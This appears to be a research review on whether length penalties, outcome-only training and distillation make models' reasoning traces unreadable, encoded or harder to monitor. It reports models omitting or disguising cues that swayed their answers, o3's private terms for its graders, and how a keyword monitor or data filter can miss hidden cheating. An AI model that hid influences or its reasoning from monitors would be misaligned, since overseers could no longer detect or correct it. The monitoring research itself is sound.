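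All of this costs money, and the compute needed to attend to earlier text grows with the square of the length. Arora and Zanette warn that a company could end up running its models at a loss to keep up with competitors.

Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues (2026) describe "overthinking", where extra reasoning uses more compute without improving the answer and sometimes makes it worse. *When More Is Less* found that accuracy rises as traces get longer, then falls. The best traces were longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models, so developers should have more reason to shorten traces as models improve.

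### Penalties, cut-offs, targets and effort settings

The simplest method is a cut-off, which gives the model no reward unless it answers correctly within a fixed number of tokens. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) used this rule and shortened outputs by more than 70%.

Other methods compare a model's attempts with each other and favour the shorter ones. One of these is a group length penalty (GLP) from the developers of the Kimi models. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested it alongside ThinkPrune, a cut-off method, and L1, a target-budget method. L1 adds an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to the prompt and penalises the model for missing the target in either direction.

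Developers can also train one model to offer several levels of effort. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) pairs three prompts, for long, moderate and short reasoning, with different penalties. The model learns to match its reasoning length to the prompt, so a user can choose the length by choosing the prompt.

These designs differ in how they treat a trace that is already short:

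| Method | Reward for an attempt of n tokens | Effect on an already short trace |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at L | 1 if correct within L tokens, otherwise 0 | No further pressure |
| Target of b tokens | Correctness − α·\|b − n\| | Pressure to lengthen it if n is below b |
| Effort setting | Correctness, less a penalty if a correct answer passes the threshold for that setting | No further pressure |
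| Comparison with other attempts | Correctness, adjusted for how n compares with the rest | Pressure continues at any length |

A length penalty that compares each attempt with the model's other attempts seems the most likely to produce a code if training continues for long enough. As the model gets terser, the average length falls too, so some attempts are always penalized for being longer than average. A fixed token limit stops rewarding brevity once the model's reasoning fits within it.

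### What one formula rewards

Arora and Zanette used a comparison of this kind:

R = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z))

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To get z, we take the attempt's length, subtract the average length of the correct attempts at the same problem, and divide by the standard deviation of those attempts' lengths. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps z to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

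With α = 0.4, a correct trace one standard deviation shorter than average gets a reward of 1 − 0.4 × 0.27 = 0.89, and one that is a standard deviation longer gets 1 − 0.4 × 0.73 = 0.71. If the model has a short style and a long style with these lengths, the short one gets more reward on average as long as its success rate is more than 0.71/0.89, or about 79%, of the long one's. Training can therefore favour brevity even if it lowers the model's accuracy by about a fifth.

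A correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, because R can't fall below 0.6 for a correct answer at this α. But training may still discourage a long, correct trace. If every attempt at a problem succeeds, the average reward is about 0.8, so training discourages the trace that earned 0.71 because its reward is below average. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative, DRPO, that gives shorter correct answers more weight but never discourages a correct answer.

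Even a small α can put strong pressure on length. Many training methods subtract the average reward from each attempt's reward, then divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all the attempts are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The shortest attempt's reward is α/2 above the average, and the standard deviation is α/√12, so the division gives √3, or about 1.7, whatever α is. On problems that the model always solves, α = 0.01 would then push as hard as α = 0.4. When Arora and Zanette tried the division, both length and accuracy fell sharply.

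Without it, they got a smoother trade-off. For their 7-billion-parameter model, the average number of tokens and the accuracy were:

| Training | Grade-school problems | MATH, a harder benchmark | AIME, a competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,626 (92.6%) | 4,044 (93.3%) | 13,173 (55.7%) |
| α = 0 | 1,346 (93.6%) | 3,340 (92.7%) | 11,725 (53.7%) |
| α = 0.1 | 813 (91.7%) | 2,824 (92.1%) | 10,893 (51.3%) |
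| α = 0.2 | 249 (88.9%) | 1,978 (88.3%) | 9,209 (53.3%) |
| α = 0.4 | 106 (82.3%) | 1,719 (83.3%) | 9,832 (51.3%) |

The strongest penalty removed 93% of the tokens on the easiest problems but only 25% on the hardest. Accuracy on the easiest problems fell by about a tenth, well within the loss the formula allows. Arora and Zanette suspect that the traces shrank too quickly for the model to adapt.

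Researchers have tried several variations to avoid this. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes one method that limits the reward for brevity to prevent a "length collapse" early in training, and another that adjusts the penalty as accuracy changes. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* notes that applying the penalty only to correct answers can make training more stable, though it was unclear why. These safeguards protect accuracy, but they protect readability only to the extent that the model needs readable text to get the answer right.

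### Four ways to save tokens

A model can shorten its trace by cutting repetition, using shorthand, leaving things out or guessing. In the pen problem, where 14 boxes hold 6 pens each and nine pens are broken, these might look as follows:

| Change | What the model writes | Is it encoded? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 × 6 = 84. Check: 60 + 24 = 84. Yes, 84. 84 − 9 = 75. | No |
| Cutting repetition | 14 × 6 = 84. 84 − 9 = 75. | No |
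| Shorthand | 14b6 84 x9 75 | Only if readers can't follow it and the model uses it |
| Omission | 84 − 9 = 75. | No; the model multiplied silently |
| Guessing | Probably 80. | No; there is no reasoning to encode |

Of shorthand and omission, only shorthand can become a code, and most shorthand never does. For example, a reader who knows the problem can work out that "x9" means nine broken pens. Omission is probably the greater worry for a monitor, because a model might drop the sentence admitting that it relied on a colleague's note.

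A length penalty might not favour a code, even in theory. Arora and Zanette prove that, for an idealised model that can learn any response to any problem, the penalty doesn't reduce accuracy at the optimum. But that model's shortest correct response to the pen problem is "75", with no trace. A real model needs written steps for some problems, and a code is useful only where it makes those steps shorter than they would be in English.

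The size of the reward also matters. Suppose correct traces average 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, and α is 0.4. Dropping a redundant 1,000-token check from an average trace raises its reward by about 0.09. An abbreviation that saves 20 tokens raises it by only 0.002, so the abbreviation would lower the average reward if it caused even one wrong answer in 400 attempts.

If the average later falls to 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 30, the same 20 tokens are worth about 0.064. The model could then misread the abbreviation about 7% of the time and still benefit from using it. The incentive to invent shorthand is therefore weak while a trace is full of repetition and becomes much stronger once the repetition is gone. Experiments that only trim long-winded traces provide little evidence about this later stage.

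Arora and Zanette's example shows how much of a reasoning trace can be trimmed. After training with α = 0.4, their model answered the question about 1 + 1 with a trace of three short sentences in ordinary English that identified the two numbers, added them and gave the sum.

### An attempt to produce compressed reasoning

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, from the SPAR research programme, reports an attempt to reach the later stage. The researchers hoped to study reasoning that a model had compressed, under tight token budgets, until it was unreadable but still worked. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a reward based on L1.

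Training began with a mixture of 10-token and 500-token budgets. After 8,000 examples, the model wrote about 270 tokens when asked for 10, and got 86.5% of the answers right. With a budget of 500, it got 88.8% right. It sometimes padded the longer responses by inventing a second problem, because the reward penalised responses that fell short of the budget as well as those that exceeded it.

They then trained a model on around 30,000 problems with a budget of 50 tokens for each. By the end, it had mostly stopped doing useful work in its trace and had become very good at writing exactly 50 tokens. In one problem, runner A finishes a 200-metre race in 18 seconds and beats runner B by 7 seconds, and the model has to find how far apart they are when A finishes. In its trace, the model wrote that the speeds and the time difference were known, then twice gave the result as 14 metres. The correct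 answer is 56 metres, because B takes 25 seconds to run 200 metres.

The researchers tried to fix this by allowing some tolerance around the target and lowering the budgets gradually. The model ended up averaging about 180 tokens, but its accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. It often used the trace to plan its calculations and then carried them out in the answer. Its reasoning wasn't always coherent, but people could generally read it. Little of it even looked like a code, unlike the strange tokens in the same project's experiments with sampling temperature.

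The large fall in accuracy makes this result more informative, because the model presumably needed some of the text it dropped. A working shorthand would have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the model didn't develop one.

The training method may have been part of the problem. The target-based reward kept rewarding the model for matching the token count more exactly, and on long runs this could make even the training reward fall. *DLER* attributes the accuracy that models usually lose under a cut-off to poor optimisation, and reports higher accuracy than earlier methods after improving the training recipe. A better recipe might have pushed the SPAR model further towards shorthand, or it might just have removed repetition more efficiently. *DLER*'s results are compatible with the second possibility.

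### Do shorter traces give less away?

Researchers disagree about whether length penalties make traces harder to monitor. Lewis-Lim and colleagues summarise two earlier results. MacDermott and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising the number of words had no consistent effect. Kaufmann and colleagues sorted trace rewards into aligned, orthogonal and conflicting, and predicted in 2026 that length penalties would reduce monitorability. They confirmed this on toy tasks with a penalty on traces above a fixed length.

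Lewis-Lim and colleagues investigated what the answer depends on. They trained three models (Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Olmo3 with 7 billion) on about 2,200 competition mathematics problems, using ThinkPrune, GLP, and L1 with budgets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. This gave 15 combinations of model and setting. They then measured two properties that other studies often treat as one.

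They measured monitorability with essentially the same kind of hint test and score as Xiong and colleagues, but with two new sets of cues. In the sycophancy test, the cue revealed a user's opinions through a short profile or through material such as emails and browsing history. In the medical test, the cue was a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer, or that doctors most often gave that diagnosis.

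Sycophancy remained easy to detect. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even though some traces were 70% shorter. The shortest traces still began with a description of the user, then connected the answer to the user's views. This is perhaps unsurprising, since one sentence is enough to say that a user leans left and would prefer a certain answer.

The medical cues were easier to lose. For most of the trained models, the score fell by 0.1 or less, but L1 with its smallest budget lowered it by more than 0.2 on all three models. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, it fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

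These losses had a correlation of 0.68 with how much the traces had shortened relative to the original model's. Absolute length didn't explain them, since Olmo3 with the smallest L1 budget wrote longer traces than the larger Qwen3 did under ThinkPrune but scored 0.49 against 0.83. This fits the idea that a model first cuts repetition and later cuts explanation that a monitor needs. A length penalty would then be roughly orthogonal to the task at first and conflict with clear explanation as the repetition runs out. This could also reconcile the earlier results.

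Some of the monitorability lost under the smallest L1 budget may have another cause, because L1 training also made the models worse in general. With that budget, their accuracy on MATH fell from around 90% to 68 or 69%. Olmo3 barely learned to follow the budgets, writing between 1,231 and 1,422 tokens on average whether the prompt asked for 512 or 3,000. GLP shortened the smaller Qwen3's traces on general-knowledge questions from 2,221 tokens to 490, close to the 399 tokens under the smallest L1 budget. But GLP preserved the model's mathematical ability, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues single out only the smallest L1 budget for its large loss of monitorability.

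A stable monitorability score can also hide an increase in risk, since it doesn't measure how often a cue sways the model. GLP made Olmo3 more susceptible to the claim about what doctors usually diagnose, which raised the probability of the wrong answer by 0.39 after training, compared with 0.25 before. If a monitor caught 80% of the affected answers in both cases, it would miss about eight affected answers per hundred questions after training, compared with five before.

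### Mentioning a cue and admitting to using it

The medical results also depend on what counts as disclosure. When the larger Qwen3 gave the cued answer under the smallest L1 budget, the monitor judged that 40% of its traces had ignored the cue, up from 6%. In one example of this omission, the original model gave the claim about other doctors as its reason, while the trained model left that claim out and made a clinical argument for the same wrong drug.

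The smaller Qwen3 still mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached on clinical grounds. The share of these cases rose from 11% to 37%. Lewis-Lim and colleagues counted them as failures to disclose, because their monitor had to judge whether the cue influenced the answer, not only whether the trace mentioned it.

A study that searched for the word "colleagues" would have counted many of the same traces as honest. On the smaller model, it might have found almost no change where Lewis-Lim et al. found a large one. Conversely, compression could improve a score based on reliance while leaving a score based on mentions unchanged. Suppose a model writes a long trace in which it mentions the colleagues, promises to reason independently and then reasons its way to their answer. Shortening the trace to "colleagues say A, so A" would turn the mention into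 an admission of reliance.

Two studies of length penalties can therefore report opposite results and both be correct. Reliance seems the better measure for detecting influence, because a monitor is unlikely to flag a cue that is described as a second opinion.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues' measure of faithfulness asks a different question: whether a trace helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. A predictor model saw a question and the model's answer, and guessed how the model would answer a related question, with and without seeing the trace. The score is

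(a_trace − a_none) / (1 − a_none)

where a_trace and a_none are the predictor's accuracy with and without the trace. For the original Olmo3, the trace raised accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%, so it provided 13.7 of the 35.8 points available, or 38%. After training with the smallest L1 budget, the score was about 22%.

The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but mostly because the models had become less consistent. If a model gives different answers when asked the same question twice, no trace can make it fully predictable. Changes in the score had a correlation of 0.87 with changes in consistency and 0.46 with changes in length.

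For example, the original Olmo3 predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no diabetes for 99% of the others, and its traces described glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with the 1,000-token budget, it predicted diabetes for 91% of patients with diabetic levels, about half of those with prediabetic levels and a quarter of those with normal levels. The traces still described glucose as the main factor, but the answers no longer followed it reliably, and the faithfulness score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. The new traces were as easy to follow as the old ones, so this drop is not evidence of encoding.

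Shorter traces weren't always less faithful. GLP cut the larger Qwen3 model's traces by 65% and raised its faithfulness score from 29.8% to 33.1%. ThinkPrune shortened the traces of two models by 29% and 42% without lowering their faithfulness scores.

All of these models trained on mathematics problems that contained no cues, so training never directly rewarded them for hiding one. The tests measured whether a general habit of brevity carried over. A length penalty in an environment where the model can cheat would reward hiding more directly, because a trace that cheats without discussing it is shorter than one that also discusses it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues didn't test long autonomous tasks, because models small enough for them to train couldn't do such tasks reliably.

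### Has length pressure produced a code?

No model in these experiments developed a working code for its reasoning. The models cut repetition, left out or misdescribed influences on their answers, or guessed. The published examples are in words people can read.

In the closest case, models trained by MacDermott and colleagues learned to get around the penalty on word count by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a program that counts words by looking for spaces would presumably miss most of them. Anyone who reads Chinese can follow this reasoning, as can most language models, so it isn't encoded. But switching languages to satisfy a length penalty is still a bigger change than the SPAR researchers got with much tighter budgets. The switch was probably easy because the models already knew Chinese.

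The KL penalty can't explain why the other models kept to readable language. Lewis-Lim and colleagues didn't use one, and Arora and Zanette set the penalty's strength to 0.001, where a small gain in reward can outweigh a large difference in probability. If a much shorter code had existed and worked, the reward for using it would probably have outweighed the penalty.

The models may never have found a code. Arora and Zanette's runs lasted 100 steps, with eight attempts at each of 32 problems per step, or 25,600 attempts per run. A code with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each attempt would have had about a 2.5% chance of appearing during a run. The SPAR run with 50-token budgets involved perhaps 150,000 attempts, which raises the chance to about 14%. Both the SPAR researchers and Lewis-Lim and colleagues also trained only small sets of added weights, which may have limited how far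 their models could change.

A frontier developer could run far more attempts and continue training long after the repetition had gone. The results are therefore good evidence that moderate length penalties don't quickly produce a code in small models, but weak evidence about heavy compression at scale. Even under heavy compression, leaving steps out may still be an easier way to save tokens than encoding them. If more capable models do best with shorter traces, as *When More Is Less* found, they can probably do more of the work between written steps, without using any tokens for it.

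## Whether rewarding only correct answers produces unreadable reasoning

Unlike length penalties and graders that read the trace, rewarding only correct answers gives a model no incentive to change how it writes. Yet some models trained largely on outcomes have produced traces containing random words, mixed languages and long runs of repetition. In most of the cases researchers have examined closely, the strange text seems to contribute little or nothing to the answers, so it does not appear to be encoded reasoning.

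DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the closest to a pure test in a large model, because it went from pretraining to reinforcement learning without any worked examples. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. Sullivan and Koller caution that the switching may not be drift, because bilingual people do it too. DeepSeek trained the later version, R1, with worked examples and a reward for keeping to one language, so R1 is a less direct test.

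### Readability in 14 models

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, compared 14 reasoning models. A language model scored each trace on how hard it was to follow, with higher scores for less readable text. R1-Zero, R1 and Alibaba's QwQ often lapsed into nonsense phrases, random words and non-English characters, then wrote their final answers in coherent prose. Their average scores were 4.59, 4.30 and 3.78. Claude models wrote much more readable traces. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to write less readable traces, and readability fell as questions got harder.

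A score like this detects odd wording but not missing steps. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a trace can be coherent from one sentence to the next and still skip a step that only a strong model could fill in.

To test whether the unreadable text mattered, Jose cut traces off where they became too hard to read and made the models answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%. The models may have needed the unreadable text, but the cut may also have removed readable working that came later. It also left the models with an unfamiliar, shortened trace and fewer tokens to compute with.

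The SPAR researchers describe a better test, based on a suggestion from Fabien Roger. Researchers would train one copy of the original model on the full traces and another on the same traces with the gibberish deleted. If both copies did equally well, the gibberish was not contributing to performance.

R1's poor score may also have been due more to the company hosting the model than to its training. Jose used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran Jose's code on the same graduate-level science questions and changed only the host. The average score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No trace scored above 5, whereas 29.4% of the original traces had scored above 7. R1 also did better with the new host, which is hard to explain if the gibberish was helping it. A commenter on the replication had also struggled to reproduce the original result.

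Hosting problems also affect models other than R1. A comment on *Not pinning your OpenRouter provider* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 inserted stray words such as "cliff" and "pigeons" when accessed through OpenRouter, but not when accessed directly through Anthropic. But the replication covered only R1, so it doesn't establish what happened with R1-Zero or QwQ.

The contrast with Claude is also weak evidence about outcome-only training, because Claude's traces might be readable as a result of other training. Anthropic trained directly on the traces of some earlier Claude models, and later models learned from examples those models had written.

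### The odd vocabulary of o3

The best-known strange traces came from OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. One contains the words "but vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) cites counts showing that "marinade" was 8,344 times more common in o3's traces on science puzzles than in ordinary text, and 6,943 times more common in its traces on alignment tests. A model has more reason to expect people to check its reasoning on alignment tests, so if o3 had been using the word to hide something, we would expect it to appear more often on those tests than on the puzzles.

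One user asked o3 to work out what a string of these words meant. The model tried first letters, ciphers and synonyms without success, then repeated a 14-word phrase, made from the same words, 14 times. This suggests the words had no fixed meaning, although o3 might handle them differently in a question than in its own reasoning.

Some of o3's other words did have a meaning. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined versions of o3 from different points in its capabilities training, before any safety training. At first, o3 rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". As training went on, it used them more often, and increasingly to mean whatever might be monitoring or grading it from outside the task. It also used "Redwood", as in Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with deception, evaluation or alignment.

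People can work these meanings out from context, so this is closer to jargon than to a code. But the researchers noticed the terms only after extensive manual review, whereas a line of "illusions" is easy to spot. A monitor that searched for "reward" or "grader" would miss reasoning that used "scoreboard" instead.

The repetitive nonsense may have come from o3's safety training rather than from rewarding correct answers. It was much rarer before that training, and Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote the metagaming study, attributes the worst of it to that stage. If so, capabilities training produced the shifting vocabulary but not most of the nonsense.

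Later models have not followed a single trend. OpenAI's GPT-5 still used some of o3's odd words. In GPT-5.3-Codex, 0.55% of reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times the rate for GPT-5. Apollo Research found that the foreign words often made sense in context and were more common when the model was stuck in a loop. By October 2026, users were also complaining about the prose models wrote for them. As an example of Claude's style, Sullivan and Koller give "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. Such prose is irritating, but a reader who knows the jargon can follow it.

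### Four explanations and their predictions

1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange text. Most of the debate concerns four explanations:

| Explanation | Effect of removing the text | Where it should appear | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful shorthand | Accuracy falls | In long or repetitive working | It saves tokens, and context makes it clear |
| Leftover habit | Little change | In the kinds of problem where it once accompanied success | The same few words recur |
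| Sampling noise | Little change | Where the model is unsure what to write next | The words vary, and disappear if the model can't choose very unlikely tokens |
| Private code | Accuracy falls | In place of readable working | Changing one symbol changes later steps consistently |

1a3orn compares a leftover habit to an athlete's lucky socks. The athlete wore them on the day of a big win and keeps wearing them, although they did not affect the result.

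Removing the text doesn't fully separate these cases, because nonsense could help a model without meaning anything. 1a3orn suggests that nonsense might push a failed line of reasoning further back in the context, helping the model try something else. In one o3 trace, the model repeated a few words many times, wrote "Ok I'm going insane", and then returned to the task. Jose favours a version of the leftover-habit explanation in which the words still help slightly, perhaps by giving the model more steps of computation. In either case, accuracy would fall without the text even though it had no meaning to decode.

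Shuffling the strange tokens is more informative because it keeps their number the same. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) ran this test on a real code, after deliberately training an 8-billion-parameter model to reason in invented tokens that have no meaning in any human language. The order of these tokens mattered almost as much as the order of words. Shuffling them lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, while shuffling an ordinary verbal trace lowered it from 92.6% to 81.6%.

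### Shorthand that saves nothing

1a3orn tested the shorthand explanation on traces from DeepSeek V3.2, which became terser as they got longer. The model dropped verbs and spaces and abbreviated names. The shorthand didn't save tokens in these examples, although DeepSeek had penalised long traces, which could have encouraged a more efficient language. The model's abbreviation "Dg" takes two tokens, one more than "Dog". One abbreviated passage used 92 tokens, while the same passage in full words used 89.

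The shorthand makes more sense as an imitation of how people write notes. Some of the Chinese in open-weight models' traces even contains typing errors. One model used the wrong character in a phrase meaning "also don't know". The right character has the same pronunciation, so someone typing Chinese phonetically could easily make this mistake. The model doesn't type, so it presumably learned the error from human text.

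This is good evidence about DeepSeek V3.2, but critics point out that it doesn't explain o3, which writes phrases like "disclaim disclaim". People don't write that way in their notes, and repeating a word isn't efficient. The critics see o3's language as drift, which can happen without any gain in efficiency if nothing keeps the model's writing close to ordinary language. 1a3orn accepts that o3 is different but regards its worst traces as a fault that better training would remove.

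The two sides also disagree about what readable traces from other companies show. Schoen argues that developers may have trained those traces to be readable, so they reveal little about what outcome-only training does by default. An opponent replies that if hidden training can explain every readable trace, no observation could count against Schoen's view. Both have a point, and few developers publish enough about their training for outsiders to tell whether they trained their traces to be readable.

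### How nonsense gets reinforced

The leftover-habit explanation has some direct support from training runs. *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a 32-billion-parameter coding model, notes that gibberish usually lowers reward and so becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning. Later it can become more common, because some successful attempts happen to contain it. The increase was especially noticeable on software tasks that took the model many steps.

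Many training methods divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which may make this worse on hard problems. If half of 16 attempts succeed, everything in a successful attempt gets a weight of 1. If only one succeeds, the average reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so everything in that attempt, including any nonsense, gets a weight of about 3.9. In a short run, a few lucky successes can have a large effect before failures cancel it out.

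A model's starting point also seems to affect whether its reasoning stays readable. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) compared several runs that rewarded the answer and its format. A model that started without example traces became incoherent partway through training and then stopped reasoning, but still received the format reward. Models that first learned from example traces stayed coherent under the same training method. Under another method, a model that had also learned from examples gradually shortened its traces. When reasoning broke down in these runs, it disappeared rather than becoming encoded.

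Rewarding only correct answers could produce unreadable reasoning because the reward doesn't require the model to use its reasoning trace. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) used a language model to look for particular features in traces from outcome-only training. Traces that had more influence on the answer were more likely to contain concrete steps and explicit calculations, which people can check.

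### Noise from unlikely tokens

A model assigns some probability to every token in its vocabulary, so it will occasionally write one that makes no sense. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Zyphra, examined brief bursts of gibberish in otherwise coherent traces. Just before a burst, the model's most likely next token was usually an ordinary word, often "the". The model then mostly ignored the gibberish and carried on. Zyphra concluded that sampling had happened to pick one of many very unlikely tokens.

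The paper tested this with min-p sampling, which rules out tokens that are far less likely than the model's first choice. In the worst checkpoint, the share of responses flagged for gibberish fell from 19.9% to 0.1%. Even a little noise can produce a rate of 19.9%, since a one-in-45,000 chance of gibberish starting at each token is enough in a 10,000-token trace.

The bursts tended to occur when the model was already uncertain, so noise could also explain two of Jose's findings. Hard questions create more uncertainty, which would make their traces less readable. Final answers usually restate a conclusion the model has already reached, so there is less uncertainty and less gibberish.

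Random sampling errors alone can't explain why o3 favoured "marinade", since they should be spread over thousands of words. But training can reinforce some of the strange words that sampling produces. Zyphra found that training probably reinforced gibberish when it appeared in successful traces.

### Nonsense beside intact reasoning

The SPAR researchers deliberately tried to produce unreadable reasoning. They trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that could already reason on mathematics problems. In some runs they raised the sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common. At temperature T, each token's probability becomes proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/T. Suppose there is one sensible next token and 150,000 others, each a billion times less likely. The model picks one of the others 0.015% of the time at a temperature of 1,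 about 1.8% of the time at 1.3, and 13% of the time at 1.5.

The experiments showed a similarly sharp change. On grade-school problems, the researchers combined a temperature of 1.5 with an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for unpredictable output. In several runs, the traces filled with strange tokens while accuracy rose or held steady. Without the bonus, or at a temperature of 1.3, the traces contained little or no gibberish.

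In one problem, Carrie wants an $800 phone, can trade in her old one for $240 and earns $80 a week. The model's trace included fragments of computer code, Thai and Korean, but the model also wrote in plain English that she needed $560 and would have to work for seven weeks.

A longer run on about 64,000 problems produced strange tokens even without the entropy bonus. The model kept writing some of them after the researchers set the temperature back to 1, so it had learned to write them. Most replaced filler words. For example, the model began a sentence with "FFFFFF need to find" instead of "I need to find". In the grade-school runs, tokens such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" appeared in several separately trained models, perhaps because the original model was already slightly inclined to write them.

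In other runs, the researchers reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model earned reward for moving away from its original way of writing and had a direct incentive to abandon English. But divergence adds up over tokens, so the model could earn this reward anywhere in its output. Models often solved the problem in readable English and then added hundreds of repeated symbols at the end. At a temperature of 0.3, they often stayed fully readable even late in training, presumably because they rarely sampled anything strange enough for training to reinforce.

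These results are evidence against a code, at least in small models. The readable text contained all the working needed for the answer, and symbols added after that working was complete couldn't have contributed to it. The models also couldn't explain the strange tokens when asked, though this is weaker evidence because models often explain their own behaviour badly. But the researchers judged whether the tokens were useful only by reading the traces, and didn't test this by deleting or shuffling the tokens. The problems were also easy enough to solve in a few lines of English, which left little for a code to improve.

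A commenter on the experiments reported that forcing a model to write too much can also produce nonsense. The commenter was training a 4-billion-parameter model to forecast real events, and its traces kept getting shorter because reasoning didn't help much. Penalizing the model for straying from about 1,000 tokens led to strange, rambling prose, and a target of about 1,600 led to complete gibberish. With a looser target of around 600, the traces stayed normal. The commenter had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it fits the idea that when more reasoning doesn't help, a model forced to write more will pad its traces with text that doesn't hurt its performance.

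### How ignored text could become useful

Harmless nonsense doesn't lower a model's accuracy, so a small correlation might be enough for the model to start using it. Suppose a model writes "Schedulers" slightly more often when it is unsure of a sum. That word can influence later tokens, so the model could learn to check its working whenever the word appears. If checking fixes one error in every 200 attempts, the average reward rises by 0.005, and training can reinforce the habit.

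1a3orn sketches a similar progression, in which strange words begin as accidents, later help the model get unstuck, and eventually become part of its reasoning.

A model seems to have little incentive to give words private meanings while it can still write freely in English. Instead of "Schedulers", it could write "not sure", which it already knows how to use. 1a3orn makes this point about codes built from small choices of wording. English already distinguishes a "robust" plan from a "reasonable" one, so a model gains little by giving those words secret meanings. The incentive would be stronger if a length penalty made the model drop its plain English reasoning, or if a task needed distinctions that are awkward to express in English.

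Giving a model spare tokens and a reward for correct answers hasn't been enough so far to produce unreadable reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues trained a model on four-digit multiplication and let it write filler freely. Its accuracy without filler rose from 42.0% to 66.5%, but adding filler at test time still didn't improve its accuracy.

Developers could test directly for when a model starts using the strange tokens in its reasoning by saving traces at intervals during training, shuffling only those tokens, and having the model finish from there. If shuffling doesn't affect accuracy early on but lowers it later, the model has probably begun to use them.

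## Training on traces written by other models

In distillation, a student model trains on another model's traces and learns to produce whatever they contain, including codes, stray words and gaps in the explanation. The student doesn't have to write these things itself before training can reinforce them, as it would in reinforcement learning. Distillation could therefore affect the readability of reasoning more than reinforcement learning does, especially if each generation of models learns partly from the last.

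Developers routinely train models on traces written by other models. Xiong and colleagues call fine-tuning on long traces a common practice, and according to Redwood Research, OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier ones. Redwood worries that later models may inherit traces that are hard to monitor, and that developers will struggle to fix a fault once they have trained many models on the outputs of flawed predecessors.

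### Why imitation skips the search

Supervised fine-tuning minimises

L = −Σₜ log πθ(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

where x is the problem and y is the teacher's trace followed by its answer. The reward doesn't appear, so training pushes up every token in the example whether or not it helped.

Imitation also has the strongest effect on tokens to which the student assigns a low probability. A model turns a raw score for each token into a probability p. If the token appears in the teacher's trace, imitation raises its score in proportion to 1 − p. In reinforcement learning, the average change in the score is proportional to p · A, where A is the extra reward the token brings, because the token is reinforced only when the model samples it. If a token used as code has a one-in-a-million probability and A = 1, imitation raises its score about a million times as much as reinforcement learning does on average.

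Imitation also teaches the student to write and read a code together, because it learns to predict each coded step from the earlier ones and the answer from the whole trace. This avoids a problem with learning a code through reward, where neither skill is rewarded without the other. Liu and colleagues used imitation to teach their model to reason with a codebook.

The student may still use the code poorly, as Guo and colleagues' results with ciphers suggest. It could copy the look of coded steps while guessing the answer. Developers also have more control here than in reinforcement learning, since they can search, filter or rewrite a fixed set of traces before training any model on it.

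### Style, omissions and codes

A student could inherit a teacher's turns of phrase, its habit of leaving things out, or a code that carries its reasoning. Only the code would be encoded reasoning. Paraphrasing the teacher's traces before training should have a different effect on each:

| What the student might inherit | Expected effect of paraphrasing the traces first | Sign in the student |
|---|---|---|
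| Surface style | The style changes and accuracy holds | Familiar phrases that don't affect the answer |
| A habit of omission | The gaps remain, because the paraphraser can't restore a reason the trace never gave | Monitors miss influences in traces that read well |
| A working code | The code breaks and accuracy falls | Changing a coded step changes the answer |

Some evidence suggests that style passes between models. Researchers who extracted hidden traces from several companies' models in early July 2026 also gave the traces' opening words to open-weight models. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, produced text strikingly similar to the traces of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on some of the 90 questions. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, did not show this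 similarity to the Claude model.

The researchers said this couldn't establish that distillation caused the resemblance, and Moonshot has denied distilling Kimi K3. GPT-5 might have learned the odd words it shared with o3 from o3's traces, or OpenAI might have trained both models in ways that favoured the same words. In either case, a shared vocabulary doesn't show that a student model has inherited a way of reasoning that people can't follow.

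### How a filter can teach omission

A student model could learn to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning, even when a developer carefully cleans the training data. Suppose a teacher model cheats in 100 of 1,000 attempts and mentions the cheating in 80 of those 100 traces. A monitor finds all 80, and the developer deletes them. The remaining 920 examples include 20 in which the teacher cheats without mentioning it.

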